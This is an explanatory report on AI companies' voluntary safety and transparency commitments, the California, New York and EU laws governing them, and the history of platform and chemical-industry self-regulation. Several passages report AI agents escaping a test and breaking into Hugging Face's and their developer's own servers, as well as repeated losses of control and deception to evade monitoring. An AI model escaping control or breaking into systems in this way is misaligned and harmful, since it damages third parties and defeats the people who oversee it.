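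Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made a weaker version of this promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

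The accord specifies more clearly than the 2023 commitments who should do the checking. But the auditors report to the company's own directors, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish their findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

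A company can generally withdraw voluntary access as easily as it grants it. It can exclude an evaluator from testing its next release, or give evaluators less time or information. Any of these would attract less attention than closing a public API. Evaluators know this, so they have a reason to avoid offending the companies they examine. The academics who studied Facebook during the 2020 election depended on the company in a similar way.

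### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about such conversations.

OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report, the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the three had done.

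Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident that July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details.

Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, a goal OpenAI had committed to. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and warned that its handling of the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement.

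The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff send to outsiders, since details of a security incident could help other attackers. Both sides could be sincere if the researchers broke a written rule while doing what they thought the job required. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing the rule or letting an independent person examine the case.

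Whatever the three did, their colleagues now have to guess how much they can safely tell an evaluator. METR still published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so OpenAI did not prevent that investigation. It is not yet clear whether employees will speak as freely in the next one.

### The case for changing a pledge

Companies wrote their first safety frameworks for a technology that changed quickly. When Anthropic drafted its policy in 2023, language models were mostly chatbots. By 2026 they could write and run software and control computers. A company that could never revise its policy would have to keep tests that no longer measured anything useful, and would probably promise less in the first place.

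The argument against pausing alone is more contentious. If one developer stops and its rivals carry on, companies that may take less care will still build the dangerous technology. The developer that stopped also loses money, staff and influence, and therefore the ability to study the most capable models. Amodei calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He instead wants legislation that would slow every leading American developer.

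Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They write that Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and relied on the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Relying on the exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little to the danger, even when this was untrue. They prefer the last option because a promise the company will not keep misleads everyone who relies on it.

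But the problem of rivals continuing their work was just as real in 2023, when Anthropic used the commitment to distinguish itself from them. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is against the company's interests, since a company needs no promise to do what already suits it. Williams and Freund also point out that the public loses a strong warning. If Anthropic had stopped work because it could not make a model safe, governments and competitors would have had to take notice. A report that describes a serious risk and announces that work will continue has much less force. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

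Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the change broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety pledges. It is also unclear how the new policy fits with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which still commit companies not to develop models whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds.

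On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, *The MisAnthropic Statement* criticized the company much more broadly. It says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, led the effort. Its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nobel laureates, safety researchers and some people who want AI to develop faster.

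Anthropic weakened its pledges, but it announced the February rewrite with a long explanation, so "quietly" is an unfair description of that change. The word better fits the exception in the footnote, because Anthropic let people go on believing that its commitment was firmer than it was. Some of the critics have ties to a competitor. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was advising xAI when it released Grok 4 without a system card, and one signatory co-founded xAI. These ties are a reason to check the critics' claims, which anyone can do by comparing the versions of Anthropic's policy.

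On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its protection against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic held back the model nine months after dropping its commitment to do so, and without requiring a rival to do so first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which suggests investors did not expect a short delay to cost it much.

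The delay is a smaller step than the one Anthropic promised in 2023. It applies to the general release of new models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), whereas the original policy required a pause in training. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself whether its safeguards are good enough to end it.

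## Laws that require AI developers to publish safety information

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's rules for AI models took effect in August 2025, and it has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. These laws make a voluntary practice compulsory, but companies still decide much of what they commit to in their frameworks.

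### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

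A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The law concerns catastrophic risks, where a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

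When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. It can do this in a system card. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports.

This duty would probably have prevented some of the late reports of 2025. SB 53 applies whenever a developer makes a frontier model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish the model's summaries on the day of release, even though Google called that release "experimental".

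Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone faces imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot request any of these documents and will see only an annual report, starting in 2027, with anonymised information about incidents.

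SB 53 also forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, and it applies when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. It does not mention reports to outside evaluators, so these provisions would not clearly protect a researcher who told METR about a danger.

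Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the publication and reporting rules, up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

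### What a company can still change

Suppose a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the company will withhold any model that fails. On 1 March the company decides that its own staff will run the tests, and that if a model fails, the company may still release it as long as the company monitors users more closely.

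By 31 March the company must publish the new framework and a justification for the change. It must still explain its approach to outside testing, even if that approach is to do very little. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk or how well it has followed its framework. If it released a model in February without the outside test, it broke the law, because the old promise still applied then.

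But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards, and it doesn't require outside approval or advance notice of the change. The law seems to let the company release a model under the weaker rules in mid-March and explain the new framework two weeks later, although the company would have to state in the report published with the model how far outsiders were involved.

The company is also the first to decide whether a change is important enough to explain, and SB 53 does not define a "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). Replacing an outside laboratory with the company's own staff surely qualifies. Changing "we will" to "we aim to" throughout a document might seem minor to the company's lawyers, but it could matter just as much.

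When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it published the new policy along with its reasons. SB 53 requires no more than that for such a change. The law is more useful against a company that changes its policy quietly or ignores it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill originally covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

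Hochul signed the amended version of New York's frontier AI law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the law closely tracks SB 53, with a few important differences. The New York law now uses California's computing threshold and also requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

One difference is who enforces the act. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer it and enforce parts of it, and the state attorney general will enforce others. A specialist office may notice a missing report sooner than an attorney general with many other cases. New York is also stricter about incidents. When Hochul first signed the act, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and that repeat violations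 could carry penalties of up to $3 million.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act covers more models than the American laws and allows larger fines. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models have the strictest duties. They must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

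A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign that month, arguing that the code went beyond the law, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

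Much of the information goes only to regulators. Under the code, signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most advanced models. They have to publish summaries only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Keeping some details from the public is sensible, since a full account of how a model's safeguards failed could help an attacker. But outsiders then have to trust the AI Office to notice a weak report.

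On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order changes and fine companies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amendments did not delay the Commission's new powers.

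The European Commission planned a cautious start. Before August, its AI Office was already holding "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice". The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a formal case against a model provider by early December, and it says most of the relevant providers are following the code. Private talks may solve problems faster than litigation, but nobody outside them can tell what a company had to change.

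| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
| Safety information for the public | Framework, and risk summaries at release | Similar to SB 53 | Summaries where necessary, under the code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
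| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### Accusations against OpenAI under SB 53

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk, a category that included its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

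OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the rule in the safety report for the same model. OpenAI may always have meant the rule this way, but a company that explains an unclear rule as it releases a model has an obvious interest in the more lenient reading.

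A second accusation, made in September, is harder to answer. In May, OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

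OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and pointed to the tests it had published under the older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objects that the older framework does not assess loss of control. On that subject, OpenAI did disclose in its card for Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, and publishing related information elsewhere does not obviously fulfill a specific promise to assign tiers.

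California does not appear to have brought a case over either accusation. In February the attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

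*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the break-in did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed the incident itself. Three of the law's four types of critical incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A serious attack on another company's servers may therefore not have to be reported.

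California alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said it tested experimental models under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

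California is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, though a court might count many violations in this case. The orders could matter more than the money because a judge could require better monitoring. SB 53 provides only for penalties when a developer breaks its publication and reporting rules.

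OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This claim has some support, since Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI also described its response to the attack as "extensive and transparent", which is harder to accept if it left more than 50 incidents undisclosed, although the two counts may use different definitions. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

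In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but would not, on its own, cover an attack on the developer's own systems, which the complaint says OpenAI's agents also carried out.

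California has started to add to SB 53. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, one setting criteria for approving organisations that check AI systems and the other creating a state register of auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). These laws regulate auditors but don't restore the compulsory audits that legislators removed from SB 53. Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

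### xAI's challenge to training-data disclosure

Since 1 January 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company, now called SpaceXAI, argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its property and is too vague.

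On 4 March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its answers, according to an extract from the ruling published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judge therefore applied a less demanding test than the strict scrutiny xAI had asked for. According to PPC Land, the trade-secrets claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so xAI might do better with more specific evidence.

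xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a group that supports the law, expected a ruling before the end of 2026 and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. xAI's position is also awkward because the EU AI Act requires a public summary of training data too, though the European version may call for different details.

Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine other disclosure laws. SB 53 might also be vulnerable because the same court, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, objected to making a company give its opinions on contested subjects. A developer could argue that its assessment of catastrophic risk is such an opinion. California could reply that developers report test results about their own products, and that many published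 such results before the law required it.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order targets laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

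An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to override the states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September 2026, OpenAI was still urging Congress to adopt national safety requirements.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead if they are at least as strict. If Congress pre-empted the state laws and added no duties of its own, publishing a safety framework would become voluntary again in the United States.

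### Weak standards and the burden on developers

Critics who want stronger regulation say these laws give legal status to practices that were already too weak. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 requires a company to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law may even encourage vague promises, because a company that commits to a specific test risks a $1 million penalty if it misses it, while one that promises to "consider appropriate testing" faces little risk of a penalty.

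Supporters can reply that even a weak duty makes it illegal to publish nothing. A large developer that released a frontier model today without a system card or similar report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would be breaking California law. OpenAI's May framework also contained specific promises that the Midas Project could check. This argument supports the law more as a disclosure measure than as a safety measure, because SB 53 allows a company to report a serious risk and release the model anyway.

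Other critics say the laws burden developers without making AI much safer. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they would create state standards while national and international ones were still developing. Fifty different sets of rules would be costly, but so far New York has copied much of California's law, and both states apply their main requirements only to large developers. Companies that already publish a framework and system cards can use them to comply with SB 53. The burden therefore looks modest, and the stronger criticism is that the laws may do little to improve safety.

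Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants federal law to go well beyond disclosure. In his November 2026 essay, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under his plan, the government could block dangerous training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was trying to shape the rules to its own advantage.

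Sacks's objection is stronger against Amodei's plan than against SB 53. A large company can pay for outside tests and withstand delays more easily than a new competitor can, and a government that can block training could also protect favoured companies. But the waiting period would also slow Anthropic's own research. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models and having people with no ties to the leading developers decide which models qualify.

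## How long the commitments lasted and why they ended

Technology companies typically kept a voluntary transparency commitment for about eight years before first restricting it, judging by 16 cases with known dates. The estimate is fragile because changing two debatable dates would lower it to five years.

None of the commitments in the table had a legal backstop at the start, because all were voluntary. The last column therefore gives only the current legal position. A plus sign marks a commitment that was still running at the last date known.

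| Commitment | Granted | First material restriction | Lifetime in years | Form of restriction | Company's reason | Legal backstop now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's published ranking code | 2023 | 2023 | Under 1 | Poorer data (out of date) | None known | None |
| Twitter's Academic Research track | 2021 | 2023 | 2 | Withdrawal | Bots and manipulation | DSA, in the EU |
| Meta's open weights for its leading models | 2023 | 2026 | 3 | Withdrawal, for new models | Safety | None |
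| OpenAI's system cards | 2023 | None before the law | 3+ | – | – | California law, since 2026 |
| Twitter's data on state-backed campaigns | 2018 | 2022 | 4 | Withdrawal | None known | None |
| Facebook's lists of most viewed posts | 2021 | None by May 2025 | 4+ | – | – | None |
| CrowdTangle | 2016 | 2022 | 5 | Narrower eligibility, then withdrawal | Incomplete picture of its services | DSA, in the EU |
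| OpenAI's details of model size and training data | By 2018 | 2023 | 5 | Withdrawal | Competition and safety | Training-data summaries, in the EU and California |
| Google's archive of EU political adverts | 2018 | 2025 | 7 | Withdrawal | Unworkable EU rules | EU law, for new adverts |
| Facebook's API for public pages | About 2010 | 2018 | 8 | Narrower eligibility | Privacy | DSA, in the EU |
| Facebook's archive of political adverts | 2018 | None | 8+ | – | – | DSA, in the EU |
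| Twitter's reports on government requests | 2012 | 2022–23 | 10 | Withdrawal, until 2024 | None known | None in the US |
| Google's assessments by the Global Network Initiative | 2013 | None | 12+ | – | – | None |
| Reddit's free API | 2008 | 2023 | 15 | Pricing | AI companies' free use of its data | DSA, in the EU, from late 2026 |
| Google's reports on government requests | 2010 | None | 16+ | – | – | None in the US |
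| Twitter's free API | 2006 | 2023 | 17 | Pricing | Bots and manipulation | DSA, in the EU |
| TikTok's hashtag search | Unknown | 2023 | Unknown | Withdrawal | Misuse by critics | DSA, in the EU |

The count for OpenAI's system cards stops in January 2026, when California began to require similar reports. The Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API are not included because both launched after the EU passed the Digital Services Act.

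### The median lifetime

Companies have restricted 11 of the 16 dated commitments, and the other five are unfinished. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, counts each unfinished case up to its present age and then drops it. At each age when a company restricted something, it divides the number of commitments that survived by the number that had reached that age. Multiplying the results gives the share that lasts beyond each age:

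- Under 1 year: 15 of 16 survived, or 94%.
- 2 years: 14 of 15 survived, which leaves 88%.
- 3 years: 13 of 14 survived, which leaves 81%.
- 4 years: 11 of 12 survived, which leaves 74%.
- 5 years: 8 of 10 survived, which leaves 60%.
- 7 years: 7 of 8 survived, which leaves 52%.
- 8 years: 6 of 7 survived, which leaves 45%.

The share drops below half at eight years, so that is the median.

The two most debatable end dates are those for Twitter's free API and OpenAI's system cards. If Twitter's openness ended when it capped heavy users in 2009, the API lasted three years instead of 17, and the median for all 16 commitments falls to seven years. If OpenAI's practice lapsed in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, it lasted two years, and the median is again seven. With both changes, the median is five years. Dating CrowdTangle's end to its closure in 2024, instead of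 the 2022 block on new users, does not change the median.

Newer commitments have not lasted as long. For the ten that began in 2016 or later, the same method gives a median of five years. Part of the gap may not be real, since people remember a free API that lasted 15 years and may have forgotten others from the same period that closed after one year.

There are only 16 cases, and they were not chosen at random. Most are well known because a company ended them or because researchers depended on them. They are also not independent, since Twitter accounts for five of them and a single announcement in February 2023 ended two of those. A different but equally reasonable list could give a median several years longer or shorter.

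### Five explanations

A change of owner or strategy best explains why Twitter's commitments ended. In January 2021 Tornes called academics one of the largest groups using the company's API and described plans to give them more levels of access. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and within about a year all five of Twitter's commitments in the table had ended or lapsed. Industry-wide pressure can't account for that timing. Hendrix quoted Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University, who said in February 2023 that other large platforms were expanding researchers' access, mainly because of new EU rules, while Twitter was doing the opposite.

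A change of owner cannot explain Facebook's 2018 restrictions, because Mark Zuckerberg ran the company before and after them. A change of strategy is a looser explanation, because almost any restriction looks like a new strategy in hindsight. Either explanation is useful only when the change was visible before the restrictions, as a takeover is.

Reddit is the best example of a new market for data. Its chief executive first said the API charges were justified by the data's value to AI companies. By June 2023, management was instead saying that the charges would help make Reddit a "self-sustaining business" (Fortune, 2023). Both reasons are commercial, but a market for data cannot explain why X stopped publishing reports on government requests, because it could hardly have sold those reports.

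Burnat and Davidson argue that platforms reveal an economic motive whenever they restrict researchers' access to data while still supplying it to commercial partners. Such sales weaken a company's claim to be protecting privacy, but they don't prove that it restricted researchers for money. A company that feared criticism would also have reason to shut researchers out and keep selling to marketers.

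TikTok's hashtag search fits the theory that companies close tools that embarrass them. TikTok removed it within days of a hostile report and complained about the conclusions people had drawn. CrowdTangle is a less certain example. Meta argued that people had used it to produce inaccurate and incomplete reports about Facebook, according to Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes*. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that CrowdTangle began as a tool for community organisers and became one for publishers. In Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle*, Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, called this a "retcon", a rewriting of history, because Facebook's staff had trained academics to use the tool and had been enthusiastic about it.

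Embarrassment is a poor explanation for the closure of CrowdTangle. Facebook kept the tool open for four years after a *New York Times* columnist began using it to publish unflattering lists of top posts, and the company also benefited from what outsiders found. Shiffman and Silverman describe how Stanford researchers used CrowdTangle in 2020 to help Facebook identify and remove 18 pages that used fake accounts to promote a son of Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's former ruler. Embarrassment explains the loss of Twitter's data on state-backed campaigns even less well, because that programme mostly embarrassed governments. Twitter's outside partners also helped it remove networks from six countries, including China and Russia, in December 2021.

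Privacy and security duties best explain Facebook's 2018 limits on its API, which followed the misuse of tens of millions of people's data. They also played some part in Reddit's decision to cut off Pushshift, the independent archive of its posts. Reagle notes in *On TheoryOfReddit* that Pushshift struggled to keep up with requests to delete posts, and that some people used it to look for messages others had deleted. The end of Twitter's academic track is hardest to explain this way, because the company had checked who its academic users were and kept selling the same posts to customers.

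Facebook and Google opened archives of American political adverts while Congress was considering a bill to require them, and kept the archives after the bill failed. Anthropic's promise to pause the training of dangerous models is a better example of a commitment that ended as the prospect of a law faded, though it is outside the table because it concerns conduct rather than transparency. The company dropped the promise in February 2026, saying among other things that it had expected governments to act and that they had moved slowly.

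This explanation is the reverse of what happened with Google's archive of EU political adverts, which Google removed just before a law took effect. The DSA may have similarly influenced Meta's decision to close CrowdTangle. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) says the tool's replacement is "designed to help us meet new regulatory requirements". A law that specifies which researchers a company must give access to can give the company a reason to build a tool for them and close the one everyone else was using.

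### What the survivors have in common

The commitments that lasted longest, such as Google's reports on government requests, cost little and mostly expose someone else's conduct. Facebook's archive of political adverts costs more, but a misleading advert usually damages the campaign that paid for it more than it damages Facebook. Even commitments with both qualities can lapse, as X's reports on government requests did for a time.

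Some of the commitments that have lasted also let the company control what the public learns. Meta decides which lists of popular posts to publish, and the Global Network Initiative keeps its full assessments confidential.

If a company releases something irrevocably, people can keep it even after the company changes its mind. Copies of Llama 2's weights and old Twitter datasets, for example, are still on other people's computers.

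Law is the most dependable protection, though it is hard to measure how much difference it makes. NetLab UFRJ found better access to data in the EU than in Brazil, where platforms' policies are still largely voluntary, even though many of the same companies operate in both. But the United Kingdom, which has no comparable law, scored fairly close to the EU. Companies may extend tools built for EU rules to nearby countries, or they may offer more in richer markets.

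### Evidence from the chemical industry

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer, and economists have measured the results. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

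The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, required every member to adopt the programme. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. In principle, using less office paper could have met the duty to reduce waste. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

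King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions data that American law requires factories to report, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much pollution a facility of a given size would normally produce in its branch of the industry, and subtracted this from what it actually produced:

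relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A positive result meant a facility was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox combined the results for each company's facilities and compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox therefore have better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it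 down.

Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

### Why unpoliced programmes attract weak performers

A voluntary programme gives every member the same badge. Suppose the badge adds $10 million to the value of a careless company's reputation but only $2 million to a careful company's, because the public already trusts the careful one. If an inspector checked members, the careless company might have to spend $15 million on improvements and would stay out. Without an inspector, it can join, spend nothing and keep the $10 million.

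The companies with most to gain from joining a voluntary programme are the ones its organisers least want, a problem economists call adverse selection. Moral hazard makes this worse, because a member can reduce its efforts after joining if it faces less outside pressure. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding. An accident at one company damages the whole industry's reputation, so each company bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness and can hope that others will do the work of preventing accidents.

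Outside checks change these incentives. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which a separate study judged highly successful. The nuclear effort involved fewer companies, which competed less, and had the backing of a government regulator. The industry's own body twice gave that regulator its assessments of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

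By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, a spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (2002). According to King in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, more successful programmes tend to have, among other things, third parties that check compliance and pressure from campaigners or a threatened law.

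*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviews research on voluntary environmental programmes, mostly ones run by governments. A programme's total effect depends on how many companies join and how much each one changes, but usually few join and they change little. The US Environmental Protection Agency's flagship programme, Performance Track, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Programmes with the greatest rewards often have the fewest members, because governments also give them the strictest entry requirements.

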